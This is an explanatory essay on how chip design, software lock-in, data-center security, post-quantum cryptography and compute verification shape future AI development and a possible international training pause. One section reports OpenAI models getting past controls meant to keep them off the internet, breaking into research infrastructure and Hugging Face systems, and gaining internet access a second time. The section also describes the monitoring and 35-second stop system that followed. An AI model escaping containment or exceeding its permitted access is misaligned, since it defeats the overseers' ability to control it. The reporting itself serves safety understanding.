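Every new AI model has to run on chips that somebody designed for earlier ones. In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea often succeeds because it fits the hardware and software of its day, whether or not it is the best idea. Neural networks were decades old when researchers found that graphics chips, made for video games, were very good at the arithmetic these networks need. The chips would not have given the same help to a rival approach that needed different arithmetic.

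The TPU's history could support Hooker's argument or count against it. The second-generation TPU, from 2017, does most of its computation in grids of 128 by 128 multipliers, which multiply large tables of numbers. Google designed it before the Transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all of today's language models, was published. Transformers made up 21% of Google's AI workload within 15 months of their publication, and they make up 74% of the 2026 workload on its training TPUs, although skeptics had expected such a specialized chip to become outdated quickly. Jouppi and colleagues say a diagram of the 2017 design still applies to every training TPU through Ironwood, from 2025.

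They take this as evidence that the design was adaptable. But Transformers may also have succeeded partly because they suited the chips. The main earlier type of language model, the recurrent network, reads one word after another, so each step must wait for the previous one. A Transformer can process a whole passage at once during training, mostly by multiplying large tables of numbers. Recurrent networks have since fallen to less than 0.5% of Google's workload. Nobody knows how well they would have done if companies had spent ten years making chips for them.

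Chip design and model design influence each other, even in small decisions. Suppose a researcher wants a network layer 300 numbers wide, and the chip's multiplier grid is 256 wide, as in Ironwood. The chip needs two passes, which have room for 512 numbers, so 41% of that capacity goes unused. A layer of 256 or 512 would leave none unused, so the researcher will probably choose one of those. The engineers who plan the next chip then study the models in use, find that most of them fit the grid, and have little reason to change it.

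Google's eighth-generation TPUs, from 2026, show how chips can influence the design of later models. Many current models use a "mixture of experts", which sends each piece of text to only a few of the model's many parts, so any chip may have to exchange data with any other. Earlier large TPU systems connect their chips in a three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around. In a grid of 8 by 8 by 16 chips, the farthest chip is half of each dimension away, so a message needs up to 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 steps. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) explains that the TPU 8i, the new chip for running models, uses a different network that needs at most seven. This will make mixture-of-experts models run faster, which gives researchers another reason to keep designing them.

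Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* says that the company designed these chips with Google DeepMind so that they could adapt as model designs change. That should help with changes DeepMind expects, but it helps less with ideas that nobody at Google has had yet or that only a competitor believes in.

This constraint is still looser than the one a railway gauge puts on new trains. New TPUs don't have to run programs compiled for older ones, because the XLA compiler translates the code again for each generation. Google can therefore change the hardware while customers keep their code. It also found a new use for the SparseCore, a section of the chip originally added for recommending videos and advertisements, by giving it some of the communication work for Transformers. In the TPU 8i, Google replaced the SparseCore with a more suitable component.

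The basic design choices and the software built on them last longest. Google can reuse its earlier optimizations on each new TPU, a form of increasing returns, and Jouppi and colleagues hope that the design will stay useful for decades, as IBM's 1960s mainframes have. The number of users is also growing. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) reports nearly 100 TPU customers and four new TPU systems in a single year. More variety makes it more likely that some chip will suit an unusual model, but all four systems belong to the same generation.

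### A software engineering lottery

Schieferdecker argues that software tools now create a similar lottery. Companies choose AI coding systems that fit their existing tools, tests, data and skills, and then adapt these to the AI systems. Programming languages are a likely example. AI models have been trained on far more Python than any new language, so they tend to write it better. Companies therefore have a reason to use Python even when another language would suit the job, and their code may then help to train the next model.

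Schieferdecker also describes "software production lock-in", in which a company that used to depend on a supplier's software may now depend on a supplier's AI system to produce its own. The company's instructions, records and tests may all fit one provider's system, and moving them takes work. The argument is plausible but mostly conceptual. Schieferdecker supports it with research on cloud computing, where incompatible formats and interfaces make it hard to leave a provider, but offers no measurements of companies trying to switch AI systems.

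There is better evidence that flaws in AI-written code persist. A study that Schieferdecker cites examined 304,362 AI-written changes in 6,275 software projects and found 484,606 problems. Of these, 89% were "code smells", signs of poor structure that make a program harder to change but don't necessarily break it. About a quarter of the problems the researchers tracked were still there in the latest version. Human programmers leave flaws too, so this doesn't show that AI-written code is worse. But there is much more AI-written code, and each surviving flaw becomes part of what the next programmer or AI system has to work with.

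Code written by AI is easier to change when people understand it. Google DeepMind says one advantage of AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule is that engineers can read and debug it. A circuit that even its users find counterintuitive may be harder to modify safely, although Google checked that the circuit it described in 2025 still gave correct results.

### Can AI make it cheap to switch?

A strong objection is that AI also makes old code cheaper to replace. Much of the cost of leaving one company's chips comes from rewriting kernels, which programmers adjust by hand to suit a particular chip. If an AI system can rewrite them in days, the earlier choice of chips hardly limits later choices.

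Suppose a company would save $5 million by switching to a different chip, but would first have to rewrite 500 kernels. If each kernel takes an expert three weeks at $8,000 a week, the work costs $12 million, so the company keeps its current chip. If AI cuts the expert's time to three days per kernel, the work costs $2.4 million, so the company switches.

The assumption is realistic. Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve has cut this kind of work from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. In *CAKE* (2026), an AI agent rewrote a kernel for Nvidia's Hopper chips to run on the newer Blackwell chips, then made its first working version about 14% faster. Moving code between two generations of one company's chips is easier than moving it to a competitor's. AI can also adapt new kinds of work to existing chips. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*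 applies the system to calculations on encrypted data, which Google did not design TPUs to do.

The most striking evidence comes from video games. A company normally sells a game as a program that processors can run but people can hardly read, and keeps the readable source code to itself. Volunteers used to spend years reconstructing one game's source code. By October 2026, hobbyists were doing it with AI so quickly that decomp.dev, a website for these projects, announced it was closing. 404 Media reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026) that the site's owners said AI had broken the community side of the work.

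TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains why the task suits AI agents. Once an agent has written source code, a computer can compile it and compare the result with the original program. If they differ, the agent tries again. No person has to judge the attempts, so the agent can make thousands of them.

This considerably weakens the claim about inherited infrastructure. Many businesses depend on old programs whose authors have left and whose source code is incomplete or lost. If AI can reconstruct such a program and translate it into a modern language, its age no longer matters much. AI-written code from 2026 should be even easier to replace, since its owners usually have the source and often the tests.

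### Where no automatic check exists

An exact copy of an old program contains the same mistakes. Comparing the copy with the original can confirm that nothing has changed, but people usually replace a program because they want it to do something different. How much easier AI makes it to switch programs therefore depends on how well a computer can test the new behavior.

| Task | Automatic check | What it leaves open |
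|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct a game's source code | Compare the new program with the original | Whether the original had mistakes |
| Speed up a kernel | Same results in less time | Inputs that nobody tested |
| Arrange a chip's components | Estimated wire length, density and congestion | Power use and timing of the finished design |
| Replace a pension office's software | Tests for the rules that somebody wrote down | Exceptions that only the staff know about |
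| Choose a chip design for the models of 2032 | None | How well those models will run |

A score that seems to be a good check on a chip layout can still be misleading. Cheng and colleagues ranked 30 of AlphaChip's better layouts by the score AlphaChip is trained to minimize, then ranked them again by measurements taken after a full design process. The correlation between the rankings, where 1 would mean they were identical, was 0.40 for the length of the finished wires and only 0.09 for one measure of timing. An AI system that lowers such a score very efficiently may therefore produce a chip that is no better.

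Writing a good check can also take longer than solving the problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that scientists using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out what their evaluators should reward. They discovered some constraints only when AlphaEvolve violated them. Replacing the software of a hospital or a power grid would raise the same difficulty, and experiments there could hurt people.

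Security is even harder to check, because a program can pass every ordinary test and still contain a weakness nobody has thought to look for. In an experiment Schieferdecker describes, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe it was secure. Today's models write better code, but users can still trust it too much. Checking already takes much of the effort. In one system of cooperating AI agents, code review accounted for 59% of the text the models processed.

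More capable AI systems may write better checks as well as better code. They could interview a pension office's staff, study its past decisions and propose tests for unwritten rules. Someone would still have to decide whether an odd payment from 1998 was a deliberate exception or a mistake. Making code easier to write also doesn't shorten the years it takes to get a new chip design into data centers, or help its designers predict which kind of model to build it for.

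A company can prepare for this by keeping its own tests. With a thorough set, it can have any AI system rewrite its code and then check whether the new version works. If the tests exist only inside one supplier's system, the company has to recreate them before it can leave, and by then the people who knew what the software was supposed to do may have retired.

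## Security perimeters designed against weaker systems

Unlike most old software, security measures can stop working even if nobody changes them and their owner's needs stay the same, because attackers improve. An AI company protects its models with a *security perimeter*, the physical, software and cryptographic barriers around an AI system, its weights and its hardware. Later AI systems may inherit a perimeter designed with weaker attackers and weaker models in mind.

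Thieves would mainly want the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, cites an estimate that OpenAI spent $78 million training GPT-4. Running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief who copies the weights avoids the training cost and could spend the same $78 million on more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The thief can also run the model without monitoring, and the developer cannot recall the copy.

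### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal model weights, including cracking passwords, bribing staff and armed break-ins. It also defined five security levels, each based on the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
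| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, standard security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them hard, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
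| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network, hardware from only the most trusted suppliers, eight independent layers |

Each level includes everything required by the levels below it. The number of layers matters a great deal if they are independent. If an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through each layer, they get through two layers 25% of the time, four about 6% of the time, and eight 0.4% of the time. But if four of the eight rely on the same piece of software, a single flaw could open all four. The eight layers are then equivalent to five, and the attacker's chance rises to about 3%.

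RAND defines each security level by the attackers it should stop, but its lists of measures reflect what those attackers could do in 2024. RAND assumed that mainly states had access to large numbers of unknown software flaws. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, the company's Astra model can find such flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step, if it has the right tools and access. A criminal group with a similar model would be much more dangerous than the ones RAND had in mind. A site could therefore have every measure on the SL3 list and still fail to stop criminals.

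RAND's experts mostly agreed about the first two levels and disagreed about the last two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

Experts also disagreed about limits on how fast data can leave. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, and a server produces 5,000 tokens a second, or about 20 kilobytes of text. If the hardware allows nothing faster, the weights would take more than three years to leave that server. But a gigawatt campus with 83,000 such servers produces 2 terabytes of ordinary output every 20 minutes, so a limit on the whole campus would either be too loose to help much or interfere with normal work. Some experts nevertheless considered such limits extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought they would not work and would badly harm legitimate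 use.

### Why SL5 has to come before the building

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve with existing technology. It expected some of the work to take years and to require companies to rethink how they build data centers.

A company can add some of the measures, such as closer supervision of staff, to a working site. Others depend on early decisions. Designers have to keep the isolated network's rooms and cables separate from everything else. They also have to prevent equipment from giving off signals that reveal what it is computing, which is easier if they can still change the walls. The rule about trusted suppliers comes too late for an owner who has already installed thousands of servers from other companies.

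Builders can also compromise a site before it opens. The United States stopped work on a new embassy building in Moscow in 1985 after finding listening devices inside the structure, and did not open it until 2000.

A company that begins a large campus in early 2027 without planning for SL5 may still be using it in the early 2040s, after two years of construction and 12 to 15 years of use. It could retrofit the site, but it would probably have to move its models elsewhere during the work.

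SL5 may not be ready by the time AI companies need it. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts most companies at SL2 or SL3 and suggests that SL5 could take five years of research and massive investment. *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a description by the research program MATS of a group working toward SL5, says companies will need the technology within one to two years and that the group plans to build a prototype data center with leading AI companies. These estimates come from people who want more spending on security, so they may overstate the urgency, but RAND's experts also expected the work to be slow.

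The Task Force's first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, 2026), concentrates on the facilities, hardware and organization that companies have to plan years ahead. It warns that private companies may not be able to meet some of the requirements without government help. The think tank IFP has proposed a national effort to reach SL5.

*Open Questions*, from a working draft of the standard, asks whether anyone can secure long-distance links between sites against a hostile state. If not, companies would have to carry large amounts of data between sites on physical storage devices, which could rule out training one model across distant sites. Companies would then have a reason to build a few very large campuses, even though many smaller ones would be easier on the power grid.

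Until recently, companies also had no common standard to build to. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the policy institute IAPS, which consulted 21 experts, recommends introducing one in stages. An analysis by Lava Labs, reported in SecurityWeek, concluded that existing data center designs cannot serve as blueprints for AI sites. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft guidance in 2026 and took comments until September 25. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, by the law firm Wiley, says the guidance could influence what the federal government requires of its suppliers. Companies that build while the guidance is still a draft may have to change their sites once it is final.

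### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

Public-key cryptography lets computers agree on a secret key over a public network and check digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or software update. Older methods rely on mathematical problems that are easy to create but very hard to solve, such as finding two large prime numbers from their product. A powerful enough quantum computer could solve these problems, so NIST has published "post-quantum" standards that use different ones.

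AI has made the move to post-quantum cryptography more urgent. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They say the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reads this as a strong sign that no general collapse is imminent. But both companies moved up their own switch to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier.

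The weaknesses are in the mathematics and have always existed. The companies' equipment was as secure in theory after the discovery as before it, but the attackers it might face had changed.

Replacing a widely used cryptographic method takes years. A company first has to find every program and device that uses the old method, including products it bought from others. Both ends of a connection then have to support the new one. A bank can't turn off the old method while some customers' phones still need it.

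The new signatures are also larger. A common older type takes 64 bytes, while the smallest version of NIST's main post-quantum signature takes 2,420. That makes little difference to a laptop, but it can be too much for a device with little memory.

Some equipment can't switch to a new type of signature. Many chips check the first program they run against a key that the manufacturer has fixed permanently. This prevents an attacker from replacing the key, but it also prevents the owner from doing so. If the chip accepts only the old type of signature, the owner has to replace the chip or find another way to protect it.

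Companies can support both methods during the change, much as the Erie Railroad's third rail let its track carry trains of two gauges. The third rail did no harm if it stayed in place, but a computer that still accepts old signatures is vulnerable to anyone who can forge one, so the owner has to turn off the old method to get the full benefit.

Anthropic and OpenAI can move to post-quantum cryptography quickly partly because they control both ends of the connections between their own machines. Changing the rest of the internet requires many organizations to work together. On December 2, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies publicly supported the US government's call for a faster transition. They include several of the largest cloud providers, as well as Apple, Google and Microsoft, which make the most widely used browsers and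 operating systems. Together they can update both ends of a large share of connections, but not the old factory controllers or hospital equipment that belong to thousands of other organizations.

### Mosca's inequality

The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple way to tell whether a change of cryptography will come in time. Let *x* be the number of years that information has to stay secret, *y* the number of years until the change is complete, and *z* the number of years until someone can break the old method. There is trouble if

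x + y > z.

The two times are added together because an attacker can record encrypted messages now and read them later. A message sent just before the change is complete, *y* years from now, must stay secret for another *x* years.

Suppose an AI company sends a model's weights between two sites, and the weights would be useful to a rival for two years. US and British authorities have set the start of 2031 as a goal for the migration, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic and OpenAI Move AI Safeguard Migration* (2026), so *y* is about four years. The table compares a break ten years away with one three years away. Both values of *z* are invented, since Anthropic and OpenAI have not published enough for outsiders to estimate it.

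| | Secrecy needed (x) | Time to change (y) | Time to a break (z) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant break | 2 years | 4 years | 10 years | 6 < 10, so the weights are safe |
| Early break | 2 years | 4 years | 3 years | 6 > 3, so the weights are at risk |

In the second case, finishing by mid-2027 would reduce *y* to about half a year. The total would be 2.5 years, which is less than three, so the weights would be safe again.

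An earlier change doesn't help with everything. A data center's plans could be useful to an attacker for twelve years or more, so with a break three years away, *x* alone is larger than *z*. Anyone who has already recorded those plans in transit will be able to read them while they still matter, however quickly the company acts now.

For signatures, *x* is zero because a forger can do damage only after the break, so the change has to be complete before *z*. If a chip can't replace its permanent key and stays in use for six years, *y* is six, and the owner again has a problem if the break is three years away. Under the replacement rule, the cost of guarding the chip is part of the cost of running it, so the owner may scrap it early.

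AI can also make *y* smaller. The coding systems that rewrite programs for new chips could find and replace old cryptography in a company's software, and a computer can easily test whether two updated programs still connect. Testing whether the new method is secure is much harder. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers, though the attack affected no working system.

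The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, thinks this is the best time for AI to become good at such attacks, because the world is still choosing its new methods. A flaw in a candidate like HAWK is easy to avoid, but a flaw in a method everyone has adopted would require another change across the internet. Green's optimism depends on AI not undermining all the hard problems at once. Companies can prepare by building equipment whose owners can safely replace the cryptography, even if the current method looks secure.

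### When the threat comes from inside

RAND's security levels mainly address people trying to steal a model. OpenAI discovered in 2026 that its perimeter also had to contain the model itself. During an internal test of hacking ability in July, OpenAI models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

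OpenAI immediately paused much of its research and checked each type of work before letting it resume. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which left out some runs where models used tools.

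A second incident followed on September 20, when a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out the new design. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), summarizes it. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. It limits what each task can reach and separates the task from the machine that runs it, and the whole group of machines from the internet. Other models continually test these barriers, and monitors check everything the most advanced models produce.

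OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system of the same name that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, so researchers don't have to build a stop button into each program. Output also stops if the system itself fails.

The 35 seconds begin only when a person or an automatic rule triggers the stop. On September 20, the monitors detected the problem within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the work continued for about two and a half hours. A faster switch saves little time if people are still deciding whether to use it. OpenAI now stops work automatically in the clearest case, when monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

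These changes are expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If a gigawatt campus ran only monitored work and its monitoring, a sixth of its capacity would go to monitoring, or about $1.4 billion a year at Epoch AI's estimate of $8.5 billion a year for such a campus. OpenAI also reports that rebuilding its research systems caused great cost and delay. In August, many tasks involving Astra were still waiting to move to the new environment. A company that plans for containment when it builds its systems could avoid much of that interruption.

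The new perimeter also limits how OpenAI can develop later models. For example, a model that trains without live internet access can practice searching only on stored or simulated pages, and may be less well prepared for the real web. The perimeter applies mainly during research. Once OpenAI's employees start using a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's messages and source code, so OpenAI relies more on the model's good behavior and on monitoring.

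OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Older models could then build part of the security perimeter around a new one. This may be the only way to keep up, but the new model could find weaknesses that the older ones missed.

### Who gets in, and who can check?

The argument for a strong perimeter is that many other safeguards depend on it. OpenAI's halt system can stop a model only on machines that OpenAI controls, so it can't stop a stolen copy running elsewhere. Monitoring has the same limit, as does a later decision to retire a dangerous model. Countries would also find it harder to verify compliance with an AI agreement if stolen weights were running in places they didn't know about.

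Some of RAND's experts therefore wanted to cut the number of people with authorized access to the weights to the low tens. Others said this was unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

A strong perimeter can also protect the people inside it from scrutiny. At SL4, RAND's list calls for companies to vet their investors and put leak prevention ahead of other goals. At SL5, it requires protection equivalent to the US government's rules for Top Secret information. Independent researchers and foreign regulators might have little chance of getting access. The Effective Altruism Forum post describes government involvement as probably necessary but risky. If only a few executives and officials knew what a powerful model could do, others would find it hard to challenge how they used it.

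Secrecy may also extend beyond the model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes five further levels to protect knowledge of how to build better AI. An employee could share some of this knowledge in a brief conversation, so protecting it means controlling what employees say as well as which files they can open. These controls could make it harder for them to warn outsiders about a danger.

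The cryptography announcement shows both a benefit and a drawback of secrecy. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that the companies have restricted access to their research. Publishing the methods could have helped attackers before anyone had time to prepare. But a hospital that wants to know how urgently to replace its equipment has to trust the companies and governments that have seen the evidence.

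The two aims conflict less than they seem to, because inspectors rarely need a copy of a model to check it. RAND suggests that narrower, more secure ways of using the weights would ease the conflict between security and productivity, and they could also ease the conflict between security and outside scrutiny. An inspector could run tests inside the perimeter and take away only the results. Ten megabytes of results would be 200,000 times smaller than 2 terabytes of weights.

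After the July incident, two outside organizations, the evaluation group METR and the research group Redwood Research, published their own reports on what had happened at OpenAI. They needed the company's cooperation to do this, because inspectors without a legal right of access can see only what the owner allows.

Inspectors with a right of access would also need a practical way in. If the original design includes a secure room and a testing system for them, these can go through the same security review as the rest of the site. If a government demands access ten years later, the owner can object, perhaps correctly, that any new entrance would make the site less secure.

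## Chips already sold and money already promised: could a later pause be agreed and checked?

Suppose that in 2029 the United States, China and several other countries want a two-year ban on training any AI model with more than 10²⁷ calculations. Each country would want *verification*, a way to check that the others were keeping the agreement. Inspectors would have to find the world's AI chips, including any in data centers they didn't already know about, and learn what the owners were using them for. The countries would also have to deal with companies that had already promised to pay for computing capacity during those two years.

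OpenAI's halts in 2026 show that a company can stop some of its most advanced work for days or weeks. A two-year pause among countries that distrust each other would be much harder. Companies are already making some of the decisions that will determine how hard it would be.

### How many AI chips are there?

Analysts measure AI computing power in H100-equivalents, after a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million, based on earnings reports, company disclosures and press coverage. Epoch AI also estimates that the total tripled in 2025, so about 10 million of the 15 million arrived that year. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, 2026 would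 add another 25 million:

15 + (10 × 2.5) = 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

The estimate of 40 million H100-equivalents is probably somewhat low. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that more than 60 very large sites, some still under construction in July 2026, represented about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27% of the world's AI computing power. That implies a world total of about 44 million (12 million / 0.27) several months before the date of the 40 million estimate.

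Inspectors would have fewer physical chips to count, because newer chips are more powerful. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs, equivalent to 2 million H100s (Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*). If the average AI chip worldwide is equivalent to two H100s, there are about 20 million AI chips.

Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, so five companies' records would account for most of the chips. If the same shares still hold, about 12 million H100-equivalents belong to everyone else, including governments, smaller cloud companies and smugglers' customers. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of what manufacturers have shipped since 2022 went to the United States and about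 10% to China.

That is more than enough to break the agreement. An H100 can perform a maximum of about 10¹⁵ calculations a second in training, and large training runs typically achieve around 40% of that maximum. At 40%, a million H100s would perform 10²⁷ calculations in about 29 days.

### Checking where a chip is

One way to check a chip's location is to measure how quickly it answers a message.

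1. A trusted computer in a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it.
3. The computer checks the signature and the time the round trip took.

Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a chip's answer arrives within 10 milliseconds of the question being sent, the cable between the chip and the computer checking it can be no longer than 1,000 kilometers, since the signal makes a round trip. A chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometers from Singapore, can easily answer a computer in Singapore within that time. A chip smuggled to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, needs at least 26 milliseconds. The owner can make the chip look farther away by delaying the answer, but can't make it look closer. The method fails if the owner extracts the chip's secret key, because another machine in Malaysia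 could then answer in the chip's place.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on exported AI chips to prevent smuggling to China. The government could check locations using timed messages, inspections or statements from the companies. In November 2026, senators were considering this and two other chip security bills for the annual defense bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip measures for the defense bill on December 3.

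The chip industry questions whether this would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not confirm Foster's account. Neither is neutral, since Foster wants the bill to pass and Nvidia would have to carry it out. The timing method itself, however, is simple.

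*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version gives the government up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose the method. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that the bill mentions only "periodic" inspections, so an owner might have time to move chips before inspectors arrive. The concern is sensible, since nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for the same reason.

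The bill's scope matters more for a pause, because it covers only chips that companies export or transfer within a foreign country and leaves out the large majority, which go to American data centers. It also wouldn't show what a chip is doing. Its main value to a later agreement would be the working keys, records and procedures that governments could extend to other chips.

### Checking what a chip does

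To check how much training a company has done, inspectors need records that the company can't easily falsify. A chip, or a device attached to it, could count its calculations and regularly store a fingerprint of the model's weights, which is a short number computed from the weights that changes if any of them change. The company would later give inspectors the program and training data inside a secure room, where the inspectors would rerun randomly chosen parts of the training and compare the results with the stored fingerprints.

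The inspectors don't have to rerun much. If a developer has falsified 500 of the recorded parts and the inspectors check 1% of all the parts, the chance that they miss all 500 is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. But chips can round numbers slightly differently, so a rerun may not match the record even when the developer was honest. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) examines both partial reruns and ways to make a model's results exactly reproducible.

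Another approach is to limit how chips connect. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while a much smaller group can run the finished model for customers. Suppose chips can communicate quickly within a small group, but each group's connection to the rest carries only one gigabit per second. Training a model with a trillion weights might require each group to exchange 2 terabytes after every step, which would take about 4.4 hours. Over 100,000 steps, the exchanges alone would take about 50 years.

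Better training methods could make that limit ineffective. Some already let groups of chips work separately and combine their results only once every few hundred steps. If the groups exchanged data every 500 steps, the same training run would need 200 exchanges, which would take about 37 days. A limit that seems strict when engineers design the chip may therefore do little to restrict training by the time a country wants to rely on it.

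The most ambitious proposal would let governments decide later what to check. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues describe a "guarantee processor" that monitors an AI chip's work and can enforce agreed rules. A secure enclosure protects the chip and the processor from tampering. The design would be open so that rivals could inspect it, and updates could change the rules. Petrie and colleagues thought companies could deploy some versions by 2027.

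This flexibility is useful because nobody knows what an agreement in 2030 would need to restrict. But whoever controls the updates could disable another country's chips. Requiring several countries to approve each update would reduce that danger, though it would slow urgent repairs. Like the security perimeters in the last section, the enclosure would have to withstand attackers with much more capable AI.

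### What can be added to an old chip?

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Only one depends on what the manufacturer built into the chip, because it uses the chip's own security features. Two use separate devices outside the chip, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower protection.

| Task | Feature of a new chip | Possible addition to an old one |
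|---|---|---|
| Check location | Secret key and timed messages | Software update if the chip already has a protected key, otherwise inspections |
| Check use | Processor that records the work | Devices that monitor network cables, power meters, reruns of selected work |
| Limit linking | Restricted connections | Slower cables with seals and regular inspections |

Computing is particularly hard to hide from a power meter, because calculations take energy whatever the owner's software reports. A site that draws 10 megawatts can run about 6,700 H100s, if each needs 1.5 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling. Those chips would take about twelve years to do 10²⁷ calculations. More efficient chips could do more with the same power, so inspectors would still have to check what equipment was on the site.

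It is therefore possible to verify old chips, and a government can also store or destroy those it can't monitor. But all of these methods require finding the chips and getting access to them, and many of the technical methods still need development and testing. The large cloud companies could fit external monitors to much of their equipment within a few years, but a secret data center would have none.

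### The number can matter more than the share

Suppose every new AI chip has reliable verification features from a certain date, and nobody adds them to older chips. The table continues the growth rate of 2.5 times a year from the end of 2026 and ignores retirements. Numbers are in millions of H100-equivalents.

| All new chips verifiable from the start of | Older chips | Legacy share at the end of 2028 | Legacy share at the end of 2030 |
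|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 40 | 15% | 2.5% |
| 2028 | 103 | 40% | 6% |
| 2029 | 259 | 100% | 16% |

If the features arrive in 2028, chips without them will make up only 6% of the total two years after a 2029 pause would have begun, but that would still be 103 million H100-equivalents. A country that hid 1% of those chips, or about 0.06% of the world's AI computing power in 2030, could train a model beyond the limit in about a month.

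Better software increases the danger from a fixed number of chips. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a model that takes a month to train on a million H100s in 2029 would take a month on only about 111,000 in 2031. The countries would have to keep lowering their limit, and inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller groups of chips.

The growth rate may also fall as companies run short of power. There would then be fewer old chips than in the table, but they would make up a larger share for longer. A pause that stopped chip production would have a similar effect on the share, and owners who couldn't buy replacements would have a reason to keep old chips running.

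Most AI chips sold in 2027 should be out of use by the mid-2030s, even without an agreement. But the forecasts that make people want a pause usually concern the next few years, when those chips will still be working.

### Threats against a rival's data centers

Countries might also limit AI development without a treaty, by threatening each other's projects. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the major powers are already in this position. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

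Their argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. A country that built it first might be able to dominate the others, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. Its rivals would therefore have strong reason to stop the project before it succeeded. They could steal information, sabotage equipment, attack computers or, as a last resort, bomb data centers. Each country would expect this, so none would openly rush ahead.

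The threat depends on where the data centers are, because a rival has to know which sites matter and be able to reach them. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building large data centers away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a wider war. Meta's campus in rural Louisiana fits that advice, though Meta chose the site for other reasons. But many older data centers are in the suburbs of northern Virginia, and xAI's first large one is in Memphis.

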